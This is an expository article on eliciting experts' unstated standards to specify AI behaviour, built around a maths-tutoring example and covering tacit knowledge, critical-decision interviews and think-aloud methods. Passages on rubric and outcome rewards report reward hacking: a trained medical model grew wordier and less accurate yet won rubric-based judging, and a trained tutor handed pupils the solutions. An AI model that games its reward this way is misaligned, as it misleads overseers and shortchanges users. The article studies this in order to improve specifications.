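# Eliciting Experts' Unstated Standards to Specify What an AI Model Should Do

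## Knowing good work without being able to say why

Eliciting an expert's standards means finding out what a skilled person looks for when judging work, and putting it in a form others can use. This matters in artificial intelligence because developers must tell a model what to aim for, and the people best able to judge its output can often pick the better of two answers without being able to say why. Most of the methods come from psychology and the engineering of earlier AI systems, and they rely on interviews, experts thinking aloud and contrasts between cases. Newer methods learn from experts' choices without requiring them to explain their reasons.

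An exchange from a mathematics lesson shows the difficulty. A tutor asks a primary-school pupil for the value of 6 times 9 + 2, and the pupil answers 99. One possible reply suggests looking again and asks what 6 times 9 is, and what you get when you add 2. Another works through both steps, gives the answer as 56 and invites questions. The language model GPT-4o wrote both replies, which appear in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026). The original conversation is real and comes from 700 tutoring exchanges with children in first to fifth grade that Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected for *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023).

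Suppose the overseer, the person whose judgment should settle what the model does, is an experienced tutor who prefers the reply that asks a question. If asked why, she might say "it leaves the child something to do", and if asked how much to leave, "that depends on the child". Both remarks are true, but a model couldn't teach the next lesson from them. Her choice also rests partly on a hunch about why the pupil answered 99. The usual mistake, adding before multiplying, gives 66, so 99 could be a guess, a misreading or some other confusion.

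### Tacit knowledge and its kinds

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who writes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His standard example is a cyclist, who can ride with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Polanyi's explanation is that we attend to a whole, such as the ride, a face or the meaning of a sentence, and rely on its parts without attending to them. Attending to something and relying on it interfere with each other, so a batsman who looks at his bat loses the stroke.

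The definition says "fully" because Polanyi allowed that people can turn their attention to the parts and describe some of them, as motion studies do for athletes. Such studies leave out the knack of putting the parts together.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that one label was covering several things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates them by what stands in the way of telling:

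- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words if someone made the effort. A tutor who never mentions the school's usual way of teaching the order of operations, because it does not occur to her that an outsider needs to hear it, holds knowledge of this kind.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes some of it.

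In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins says that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to anyone who lacks them. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. The tutor's sense of how much help is too much seems similar, because it depends on what teachers and parents accept as teaching.

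*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical article on the book, objects that Collins often classifies tasks when he means to classify what people know. For example, a robot might ride a bicycle using a formula that relates its speed and lean to the curve it must steer. Collins counts this as making cycling less tacit, although human cyclists can explain no more than before. The objection matters for elicitation because an interviewer needs what this tutor can say, and knowing that somebody could in principle write the task down is little help.

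### Why a standard goes unstated

An expert who is asked about a standard may still fail to state it for any of three reasons, each of which calls for a different procedure.

An expert's judgment has often become automatic. A tutor who has seen thousands of wrong answers no longer goes through steps that she could report, and if Polanyi is right, making her watch herself may make her work worse. It is better to ask her to go back over one particular reply, or to talk while she writes one, and to work out general rules afterwards. Her account still needs checking. Polanyi cites experiments by Lazarus and McCleary in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. An expert can be just as mistaken about her cues, the features of a situation that she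 notices and acts on. One way to check is to test whether the cue she names predicts her later choices.

In other cases the expert sees a difference but can't put it into words. Polanyi's example is the human face. The British police of his day kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Asking the expert for a definition yields little here. It is easier for her to compare two cases and say how they differ, and if she can't, her choice between them is still usable evidence. But the cases must contain whatever she relies on to judge them. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Similarly, a tutor may be unable to judge between two replies without seeing the pupil's earlier messages.

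Sometimes the overseer has no finished standard to report. She works out what she thinks as she sees cases, particularly cases that no human tutor would have produced. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) contrasts the engineer's view of knowledge as something to extract with a social-science view of it as social, hard to pin down and in flux. Elicitation therefore has to go in rounds. Wang and colleagues met their teachers weekly, listed the decisions behind a good reply, and kept editing the options as the teachers applied them to new conversations. This process probably creates part of the standard it records. If a teacher's choice on Friday contradicts one on Monday, she may have changed her mind, and an analyst who treats every inconsistency as noise will average the two choices and miss the change.

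### The forms a specification can take

What is elicited from experts has to be turned into a specification, which is whatever defines what a model should aim for. Five forms are common. The entries for the tutor are illustrations.

| Form | What it might hold for the tutor | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Ask before you tell" | The model reads them in its prompt, the text it receives before answering |
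| Constitution: a short list of general principles | "Support the learner's own reasoning" | A model judges or revises answers by the principles, usually during training |
| Rubric: a list of criteria, usually weighted | "Does not state the result" (3 points) | A judge marks each criterion, and the total becomes a test score or a training reward |
| Example cases | Pupils' errors, each with a good tutor's reply | The model reads them in its prompt or trains on them |
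| Reward model | Nothing readable; a score learned from tutors' judgments | Training pushes the tutoring model towards replies that score higher |

Training changes the model itself, so its effect doesn't depend on someone including the right prompt. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried both prompting and training with the same 27-billion-parameter model. With an ordinary prompt, the model scored 0.52 out of 1 for avoiding excessive help. A prompt that spelled out the scoring rubric raised this to 0.81. After reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, it scored 0.76 with the ordinary prompt. Stating the standard therefore worked slightly better than training on this measure, though someone had already managed to put this standard into words.

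Rubrics and constitutions differ mainly in scope. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method with one fixed set of principles for every task, to rubrics written separately for each prompt. Each criterion in such a rubric is a single requirement that an answer meets or fails.

Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons. A tutor, for example, sees two replies to the same pupil and picks the better one without giving a reason. After many such choices, a model learns to score replies so that the ones people chose tend to get higher scores (a later section covers the Bradley-Terry model, the usual link between choices and scores). This suits an overseer who can see which reply is better but can't say why. It can also capture preferences that written criteria miss. In *Verifiable,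 Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate that these make up between 15% and 39% of shared preference in humour, creative writing and peer review. But nobody can read the resulting model and correct it.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o rate tutoring replies for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and compared its ratings with those of eight people with tutoring experience. The two rankings correlated at 0.71 overall, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. The correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality closest to what the tutor cares about here. The eight people's pooled usefulness ratings were quite reliable (0.82), so disagreement among them doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

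### When only the statable part counts

Suppose the tutor lists only the qualities of a good reply that come to mind easily. The rubric might give 4 points for the correct result, 3 for multiplying before adding, 2 for showing the working, and 1 for being friendly. The reply that contains the answer, 56, would score all 10 points, while the reply with a question would score 4, for the order of the steps and the friendly tone. Each item is reasonable, but a model trained on this rubric will learn to give students the answer.

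Adding the obvious missing criterion, "leaves the pupil to find the answer", for 3 points doesn't change the ranking, because telling still scores 10 out of 13 and asking scores 7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, meaning that under a weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the loss on easier ones. The new criterion would have to be worth more than 6 points to reverse the order, which is more than the correct result is worth. Few tutors would suggest that weighting unless they had seen the two replies.

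Research instruments can contain similar omissions. Cho and colleagues adopted Wang and colleagues' definition of usefulness but found that it did not explicitly penalise replies that give away the answer, so they added a sentence saying that useful replies guide pupils to correct themselves. Other designers of tutoring systems now name this fault explicitly. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training tutors to teach by questioning, scores control of answer leakage separately from accuracy. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage to include giving the decisive calculation, or narrowing the search so far that the learner no longer constructs the key step. Under that last criterion, even the reply the tutor preferred may count as leakage, because it tells the pupil to multiply first, which may be the step the pupil had missed.

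An alternative to the list is to reward the tutor for what the pupil learns. Macina and colleagues tried this with a simulated pupil, another language model, which they tested on a fresh variant of the problem with the tutor's words hidden. They also required the tutor to be factually correct and not to hand over the solution, each judged pass or fail. When they removed both conditions, a 4-billion-parameter tutor gave the solution away in 61% of dialogues, against 31% with them, yet the measured learning gain was nearly the same (0.23 against 0.25). This was one training run per condition, and a language model that copies an answer is a poor guide to what a child would retain. Still, the experiment shows that a plausible outcome measure can miss what the overseer cares about. Under the full method, the trained tutor stopped asking for independent work entirely, because the benefits of that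 work appear over several problems and each training dialogue covered only one.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern outside teaching. They trained a model on medical questions with rubric scores as the reward, then had three leading language models compare it with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also much wordier and less accurate. In the rubrics the team analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking that its content was true or that unwanted material was absent. These rubrics were largely machine-written, but those physicians wrote for HealthBench, a medical test set, lean the same way (76.1% against 22.5%). The imbalance is only correlated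 with the worse answers, and the judges were all models, but the result fits the tutor's case, where it was easier to think of what a good reply contains than what it holds back.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Engineers ran into unstated standards long before they trained language models. Expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s, applied if-then rules to stored facts, and engineers had to get those rules from experts such as physicians and geologists. By then the field regarded this step, rather than the programming, as the main bottleneck, because experts could not say all that they knew and turning what they did say into usable rules took a lot of work. Researchers developed structured interview methods for this in the same decade.

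Expert-system developers also made their own work harder. According to Díaz and Smith, Diana Forsythe studied these developers at work and found that they treated knowledge as rules that hold in every setting, so they often consulted only one expert or a handful.

Machine learning later made it possible to skip the interview, because an expert could label data and a program could be trained to find the pattern. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that involve experts and found that researchers mostly use them for textbook knowledge, for instance by having them label data, and often do not define what makes someone an expert. Wang and colleagues went back to asking experts about their reasoning. They had teachers rewrite tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes, then discussed with the teachers what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why.

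## Interviews about past decisions: the critical decision method

Wang and colleagues were doing cognitive task analysis when they asked teachers what they had noticed in a pupil's mistake. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, use this name for a family of methods, mostly based on interviews, for finding out how experts think during difficult work. An analyst draws out the expert's knowledge, analyses the transcripts, and presents the results in a form others can use, such as a table of cues. In the critical decision method, which belongs to this family, the analyst asks mostly about one event the expert remembers rather than about her general rules.

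The standard account of the method is *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989), by Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the procedure at greater length. The method grew out of the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954 after wartime work with American aircrews. Flanagan had people recount specific occasions when someone did a job notably well or badly, so that investigators could work from behaviour instead of opinions about what the job required. A Flanagan-style account of the tutor would record that she asked a question and the pupil then found the answer. An interviewer using the critical decision method would use the same incident to learn what she was thinking, for example what about 99 made her ask.

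Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents that were unusual but went well only because someone experienced was in charge. They avoided routine cases, which experts handle automatically and have little to report about, and wholly unfamiliar cases, in which the expert is a beginner too.

### How an interview runs

The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident in which she made the decisions herself and a less experienced person would probably have gone wrong. Klein and MacGregor preferred events from the previous three months and welcomed errors as well as successes. Cibulski, Dimara and colleagues, who used the method with engineers, warn in *Supporting Domain Characterization in Visualization Design Studies With the Critical Decision Method* against choosing a case in which the expert could simply follow a formal procedure.

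The expert then tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts only for small clarifications. Next, the interviewer arranges the events on a timeline, noting what the expert knew at each moment, and tells the story back to her so she can correct it and fill gaps. The timeline shows the decision points, where someone could have read the situation differently or done something else. The expert may have passed through some of them without noticing she had a choice.

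In a further pass, the interviewer goes through the decision points one at a time, using probes, which are prepared questions about one aspect of a judgment. The interviewer finishes with what-if questions that change a detail of the event. The main probes are below, with example questions for the tutor.

| Probe | What it is for | Question to the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Finding what she saw or heard that shaped her view of the situation | "What struck you about 99?" |
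| Information | Finding what else she knew and how far she trusted it | "What had this pupil done earlier?" |
| Causal factors | Finding what she thought was producing the situation | "Where do you think 99 came from?" |
| Goals | Finding what she wanted at that moment, and whether it changed | "What did you want the pupil to do next?" |
| Options | Finding what else was possible and why she didn't do it | "What other replies could you have sent?" |
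| Analogues | Finding earlier cases that influenced her | "Did it remind you of another pupil?" |
| Novice mistakes | Bringing out knowledge she takes for granted | "What would a new tutor have written?" |
| Missing data | Finding what she would have liked to know | "What would have made you surer?" |
| What-ifs | Finding what she expected, and when she would act differently | "What if the answer had been 66?" |

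### A short interview with the tutor

The following interview and its events are illustrative. The tutor's reply to a pupil who answered 99 is a suitable incident because 99 is an unusual mistake. Pupils who get this problem wrong usually add first and answer 66. The tutor's first account is brief. She says the pupil got the problem wrong, she asked a question, and the pupil worked it out.

The timeline shows that the pupil had answered two multiplication questions correctly and then sent 99 within a few seconds. The tutor began typing an explanation of the order of operations, deleted it, and asked what 6 times 9 was and what you get when you add 2. The pupil wrote "54" and stopped. She waited, and the pupil added the 2.

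The interviewer asks why she deleted the explanation. "Because it wasn't 66," she says. After a few more questions she points out that 99 is 9 times 11, which a pupil would get by misreading the 6 as a 9 and then adding before multiplying. But the pupil answered so fast that 99 could also have been a guess. Either way, asking for 6 times 9 would make the pupil look at the numbers again.

She did not ask how the pupil got 99, which would have given less away, because she had tried that twice earlier in the lesson and the pupil had written "dunno" both times. If the answer had been 66, she would have asked which part to work out first, since the multiplication was correct. If the pupil had then got 6 times 9 wrong, she would have gone back to an easier multiplication.

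| Decision | Cues | Options rejected | Likely novice error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lies behind 99 | It isn't 66; it is 9 times 11; it came within seconds | Treating it as the usual mistake | Explains the order of operations |
| How much help to give | Earlier products were right; "how" questions got no answer | Working through both steps; asking how the pupil got 99 | Gives 56 with a clear explanation |
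| What to do after "54" | The product is right; the pupil has stopped | Adding the 2 herself; repeating the question | Fills the silence with the answer |

In the first section, the tutor could say only that the right amount of help "depends on the child". The interview gives some idea of what it depends on, but one incident is not enough for a rule. Whether a pupil can answer "how" questions might matter in every lesson or only with this pupil. An analyst would need more incidents, and preferably more tutors, to find out.

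### Decisions that experts don't notice making

The method took shape in a study of fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents and identified 156 decision points. The officers rarely thought they had chosen anything, although the researchers had expected to hear about difficult choices between options. At 127 of the points, the officers recognised a familiar type of situation and did what it called for. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the points.

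The team called this recognition-primed decision making. Once an expert recognises the type of situation, she also knows what she can achieve, what to watch, what to expect and what people usually do. If there is time, she imagines doing the usual thing and looks for another option only if she foresees trouble. One commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from a metal support beside a highway overpass. He pictured the standard harness, realised that it fastened from the front, and rejected it. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. He then thought of a ladder belt, which buckles from behind, and ordered it. He had considered the three one at a time, without comparing them, in less than a minute.

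This result suggests that an overseer may not have compared the two replies while working. It may be more productive to ask her what kind of mistake she took 99 to be, and what gave her that impression, than to ask "Why is this reply better than that one?"

Probing also showed when a simple rule applies. At one house fire, a commander sent a crew inside to put water on the seat of the fire, as any manual would advise. The interviewers asked whether anyone would have taken the hose round the back instead. He answered that people who should know better did this too often, and that it was usually a mistake because water from the back drives the fire further into the house. It could still be right if the house was empty or not worth saving. Other officers gave cues precise enough to teach, such as that smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds of water reaching the seat of the fire. But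 they couldn't describe the spongy feel of a roof with fire beneath it. To a newcomer every roof feels spongy, and firefighters learn the difference by walking on both kinds.

Some of the material in the study came from the analysts rather than the officers. One officer ordered his crew out of a burning house shortly before the floor collapsed, and put it down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues plausibly infer that the room was too hot and too quiet for the fire he thought he was fighting (the real fire was in the basement). They also had to work out many of the alternatives at the decision points, and sometimes suggested options that only a novice would consider. To avoid hearing only what they hoped to hear, they first pressed for signs of deliberate comparison and accepted another account only when an officer could give none.

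The team did not formally test whether two analysts would code the same interview alike, because the work took too long. Interviews generally lasted two hours, and coding took three to seven hours per incident, or at least 96 hours for the whole set. Colleagues read and criticised each other's analyses instead, so the figure of 127 depends on one team's reading of its own interviews. For projects with less time, *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (Klein, 2020) lists a streamlined set of interview methods called Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, which includes a "knowledge audit" with probes covering the main kinds of expert knowledge.

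### Cues missing from the textbooks

For *Critical Decision Method* (1993), Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed experienced neonatal intensive care nurses about babies who were developing infections. Nurses often attributed their early suspicions of infection to intuition, but the interviews produced 70 cues, 25 of which did not appear in the medical literature of the time. Looking for cues has remained a common use of the method in nursing. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review, found eight studies, five of which investigated the cues and factors that nurses use.

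A cue missing from the textbooks is not necessarily a good one. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, gives the example of necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns. Any of several small changes may be its first sign, but infants are likely to show all of them at some point during a stay in intensive care. Experienced nurses therefore follow the signs over time and watch for clusters, which the nursing literature did little to teach.

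A list of cues would lose this pattern. It may also mislead if the analyst collects only cases where the danger was real, because those cases don't show how often the same cue appears when nothing is wrong. The tutor's interview has the same gap. A quick answer made her suspect a guess, but many quick answers are correct. The analyst should also ask about occasions when she noticed the cue and rightly ignored it.

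### How much experts leave out

Advocates of cognitive task analysis often say that experts who describe a task without help leave out about 70% of the decisions in it. The figure is associated with Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, and the best-known evidence for it comes from studies of surgeons.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues had ten trauma surgeons explain how to place an emergency shunt in the femoral artery. Four described the procedure from memory, five described it using instruments and visual aids, and one had a full cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who relied on memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. However, the final protocol came from the single interview, with an eleventh surgeon's approval, so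 the method being tested largely determined which steps counted as necessary.

Sullivan, Yates and colleagues found a similar figure in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014). They filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, and compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews. The surgeons left out 73% of the decision steps and 51% of the actions. But the list had only five decision steps, so each omission changed a surgeon's score on decisions by 20 percentage points. When interviewers later prompted the same surgeons, the share of steps they mentioned rose from 44% to 66%.

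Experts plausibly leave out a lot, and decisions more often than actions. The 70% figure comes from a handful of surgeons and two short emergency procedures, and it can't be applied to tutoring, which has no agreed list of steps to count against. The prompted result is more useful for planning because surgeons still missed about a third of the steps with an interviewer's help, which is a good reason to interview more than one expert.

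### Memory rebuilt after the event

The main objection to these interviews is that people reconstruct memories instead of replaying them. The expert already knows how the event ended and has probably told the story before. Thirteen of the 32 fireground incidents were more than a year old, and four were more than five years old. Even a fresh memory may not include what prompted an action. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour with plausible theories instead of observing their own thinking.

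Klein and colleagues reply that people generally report unusual events at work more accurately and completely than routine ones. Going over the event from more than one point in time also helps, as it does with eyewitnesses. They treat introspection as an indirect measure of thought and a good source of hypotheses, which other evidence then has to support. Klein and MacGregor add that memory for critical incidents seems good even after a year, since the events were vivid and the people involved had gone on thinking and talking about them. The talking could also count against the method, because retelling a story can change it.

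The reply is reasonable, but the fireground study didn't test it. Two of the accounts were of the same fire, given by officers of different rank, but the analysis counts them as separate incidents and doesn't use them to check accuracy. The eyewitness evidence is about remembering what happened, while a specification mostly needs the reasons for a decision.

When tutoring happens by text message, the interviewer can build the timeline from the log, which shows what the pupil wrote and when, instead of relying on the tutor's memory. The tutor may still be wrong about why she replied as she did. This matters less for a specification than for a history of her thinking, because a reason she made up afterwards can still be a good instruction. The test is whether she approves of replies to new pupils that follow it. Asking her to think aloud while she writes (the subject of the next section) would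 shorten the delay between her decision and her explanation, but that method is impractical for events that can't be scheduled, such as unusual fires.

The choice of incident is harder to correct. Klein and MacGregor warn that vivid and recent events come to mind too easily, which can bias what an expert chooses to describe. A tutor asked for a challenging case will remember an answer of 99 before an answer of 66, but a tutoring model will see far more answers of 66. Interviewers therefore need to ask about ordinary work as well as unusual incidents. In a study of data analysts, Klein's group first established the usual procedures and objectives, then asked about expertise.

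### Interviews as material for language models

Wang and colleagues simplified what they learned from four mathematics teachers into three decisions. When a pupil makes a mistake, the teacher identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy for responding, and decides what the response should achieve. For the answer 99, she might decide that the pupil guessed, that she should ask a question, and that the question should lead the pupil to notice the mistake. Each decision has a list of options, so teachers can label many conversations consistently and developers can put the labels in a model's prompt. A later section covers whether these labels improve the model's replies. The simplification leaves out most of the tutor's table. For example, a label can record that she suspected a guess, but not that an answer of 66 would have changed her mind.

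A commercial platform described in *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, keeps more of this detail. The report cites the critical decision method as a forerunner. The platform turns interviews and work records into material for AI agents, recording each case's context, cues, judgment, action, boundaries and outcome. It keeps the practitioner's explanations separate from model-generated ones, which guards against one of the problems in the fireground study. The platform then uses the cases to build libraries of rules, constraints, exceptions and bad examples, along with procedures that an agent can call on.

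The company tested the system on 177 questions drawn from the fields of 20 practitioners, including accounting, healthcare and mediation. A language model scored the answers out of 100:

| What the model had | Mean score | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No practitioner material | 70.63 | 16.2 seconds |
| The original files, searched for relevant passages | 79.75 | 34.0 seconds |
| The platform's libraries and procedures | 89.58 | 57.1 seconds |

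The platform beat both alternatives on 176 of the 177 questions. But the company was evaluating its own product, and no human expert scored the answers. A language model may favour the orderly, checklist-like answers that such a system tends to produce. Without the score for use of tools and skills, where the platform had an obvious advantage, the platform still led the original files by about 9.3 points, but the other scores could reflect the same preference. People had also checked little of the extracted material. Of 818 candidate entries in the completed review jobs, nine had full human verification and 331 were still waiting for it.

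The scores don't isolate the effect of interviewing either. The system that searched the original files had access to the same interviews, so its 9.83-point deficit reflects how the platform organised and used the material. The 9.13-point gain over the model with no practitioner material combines the effects of interviews, manuals, spreadsheets and other records. The closest thing to a separate measurement comes from one mediator of workplace injury disputes, whose only source files were two interviews. On eight questions, the model scored 73.34 without the interviews, 80.80 when it could search them, and 90.58 with the platform's version. This suggests the interviews contained something useful, but the test covered only one person and eight questions, and the company did not compare interviewing methods.

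## Recording experts as they think aloud

In a think-aloud session, an expert says what is going through her mind while she works, and an analyst studies the recording. An interview about a past event, by contrast, depends on what she remembers. The standard think-aloud procedure comes from K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that psychologists were wrong to dismiss everything people say about their own thinking, because the reliability of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it. In a session, the tutor might read a pupil's message and two possible replies, and talk until she has picked one.

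### Collecting and coding the recording

Many experts can't think aloud on the job. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give the example of a doctor, who would often frighten patients by voicing every possible diagnosis. Researchers therefore recreate the task somewhere nobody can react to what the expert says. Adriaan de Groot, who pioneered this approach, gave chess players positions from unfamiliar games and had them think aloud while choosing a move. Later research found that success at this task correlates closely with success in tournaments. The tutor can think aloud while reading logged conversations, with no pupil listening.

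The wording of the instruction matters because "Tell me what you think" sounds like a request for an opinion. According to the research notes *think alouds*, the 1994 handbook *The Think Aloud Method* recommends "Try to say everything that goes through your mind". In *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*, the experimenters also told participants not to do any extra thinking or filter what they said.

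People then need a warm-up, because most of them, especially students, expect to explain themselves to a listener. Ericsson and Simon suggest having them multiply 24 by 36 in their heads. Someone who is thinking aloud correctly will say things like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "let's see", which wouldn't teach a listener how to multiply. The handbook allows up to 15 minutes of practice on a task similar to the real one but perhaps easier. The tutor could practise on replies to a different pupil.

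During the task, the experimenter speaks only when the expert falls silent, and says only "Keep on talking". A question such as "What do you make of the tone?" would suggest to the expert that tone is important. The experimenter must save the probes used in the critical decision method until the expert has finished.

The analyst transcribes the recording, including pauses and false starts, and divides it into segments, usually short phrases that each express one thought. The analyst then gives each segment a code, such as "cue" or "choice". Ericsson and Simon recommend working out beforehand the different ways someone could do the task, which makes it harder to fit the codes to what one expert happened to say. A second person should code some of the transcripts independently, so the team can measure how often the two coders agree.

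### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon theorize that people can report whatever is in their short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report the intermediate result 315, because she has to remember it while she works out the rest. If she adds 3 and 4, she can report only the 7, because she retrieves it from long-term memory without any intermediate steps.

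The theory distinguishes three levels of verbalisation:

- At Level 1, people say a thought that is already in words. The tutor might murmur "fifty-four, add two" as she checks the sum.
- At Level 2, they put a thought into words that came in another form, such as an image. The tutor sees a long block of text and says "bit of a wall". Finding the words may slow her down, but she doesn't have to attend to anything new.
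- At Level 3, they do extra mental work to produce what the researcher wants. They may have to select one kind of thought, observe something they would normally ignore, or come up with a reason.

Thinking aloud covers only Levels 1 and 2. An instruction can push people to Level 3 even when it doesn't require them to give reasons. For example, drivers told to report every hazard they notice have to check whether each thought counts as a hazard. A tutor told to mention anything that gives away the answer would have to do the same kind of checking, and would probably become more alert to giveaways than usual.

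Explaining a choice requires more from the expert, because she may not have had a reason in mind when she made it. She now has to find one and put it in terms someone else can understand. Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards more orderly ways of working, which are easier to describe. Even a sensible explanation then comes from a different process than the one the researcher set out to record.

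### Two replies judged aloud

In the following illustration, the tutor thinks aloud about the two replies to the pupil who answered 99. She first reads the reply that asks a question, then the one that works through the sum.

| What the tutor says | Code | What the analyst notes |
|---|---|---|
| "ninety-nine... not sixty-six" | Cue | This isn't the usual wrong answer |
| "six times nine, then add the two... bit of a giveaway" | Criticism | The asking reply reveals the order of the steps |
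| "and this one... fifty-six, there it is" | Cue | The telling reply states the result |
| "very clear, though" | Approval | The telling reply explains the sum well |
| "nothing left for them" | Criticism | The telling reply leaves the pupil no work |
| "yeah, first one" | Choice | She prefers the asking reply |
| "because children remember what they work out themselves" | Explanation | She gives a general reason after choosing |

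A developer who saw only her choice would learn that the asking reply is better. The transcript also shows that she sees a fault in that reply, so one that let the pupil decide what to do first might be better still. It also shows that she chose against the telling reply even though she noticed its clarity.

The last remark is Level 3. She made it after choosing, and it is a complete sentence meant for a listener, whereas the others are fragments. The analyst should keep it but label it as an explanation. The transcript also doesn't prove that "nothing left for them" determined her choice, since it could have been a passing thought. To find out, the analyst would need her choices on many pairs of replies, including some in which the reply that leaves the pupil more work is worse in other ways.

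### Whether talking changes the judgment

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies to find out whether verbal reports change how people perform. According to the review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, they found that simply voicing thoughts had no effect, while having to explain them improved performance. The review adds that the effect of thinking aloud may depend on the task. Other researchers have found that verbalising can make it harder to recognise faces or solve puzzles that need a sudden insight. Ericsson (2002) responded that participants in such experiments give prescribed descriptions rather than expressing their thoughts freely.

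Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the meta-analysis, so results from other teams are valuable. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people combine four numbers to make 24. People thinking aloud solved 49% of the problems, while people working silently on the same problems solved 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Those thinking aloud also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds per problem against 117.7. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing their approach much.

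Explaining their reasons can make people worse at judging quality. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they chose their degree subject. The second group's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with only 0.11 for the students who had analysed the jams. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the experiment in detail.

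Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people give reasons that come easily to mind and then base their judgment on them. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups moved away from expert opinion. Evaluating attributes also made the courses seem more alike. A tutor makes a similar evaluation when she fills in a rubric before deciding which reply she prefers. Spangher and colleagues report a parallel in trained preference models, which lost more of the preference that people can't articulate when the researchers emphasised stated criteria more.

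The jam result warrants caution. According to the MIT Press Reader, most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have forgotten some of what they tasted. In an early version, students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five such students. The students also lacked expert tasters' vocabulary. Giving reasons might impair an experienced tutor's judgment less, because teachers discuss pupils' work all the time. Still, there is no harm in recording her choice before asking for her reasons.

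### What people cannot report

The best-known criticism of self-reports is a 1977 review by Nisbett and Wilson (the same Wilson as in the jam study), which Klein and colleagues cited when discussing the weaknesses of interviews. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have "little or no introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". Their evidence came from experiments in which something influenced participants, who then failed to mention it or gave a plausible but wrong explanation. In some cases, people who had not taken part in the experiment gave much the same explanations as those who had.

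The finding offers a way to check an expert's reasons. If people who have never taught give the same reasons as the tutor for preferring the reply that asks a question, her account may be true, but it isn't evidence of anything she has learned from teaching.

Ericsson and Simon replied that the experiments had mostly used questions that participants couldn't answer from memory. Some participants had to say why they behaved differently from a group they had never seen. Others had to say what they would have done in different circumstances, or summarise their behaviour over many trials. Some answered after such a long delay that they had forgotten the relevant thoughts. A participant who is asked "Why do you suppose you did?" may reasonably take the question as an invitation to speculate.

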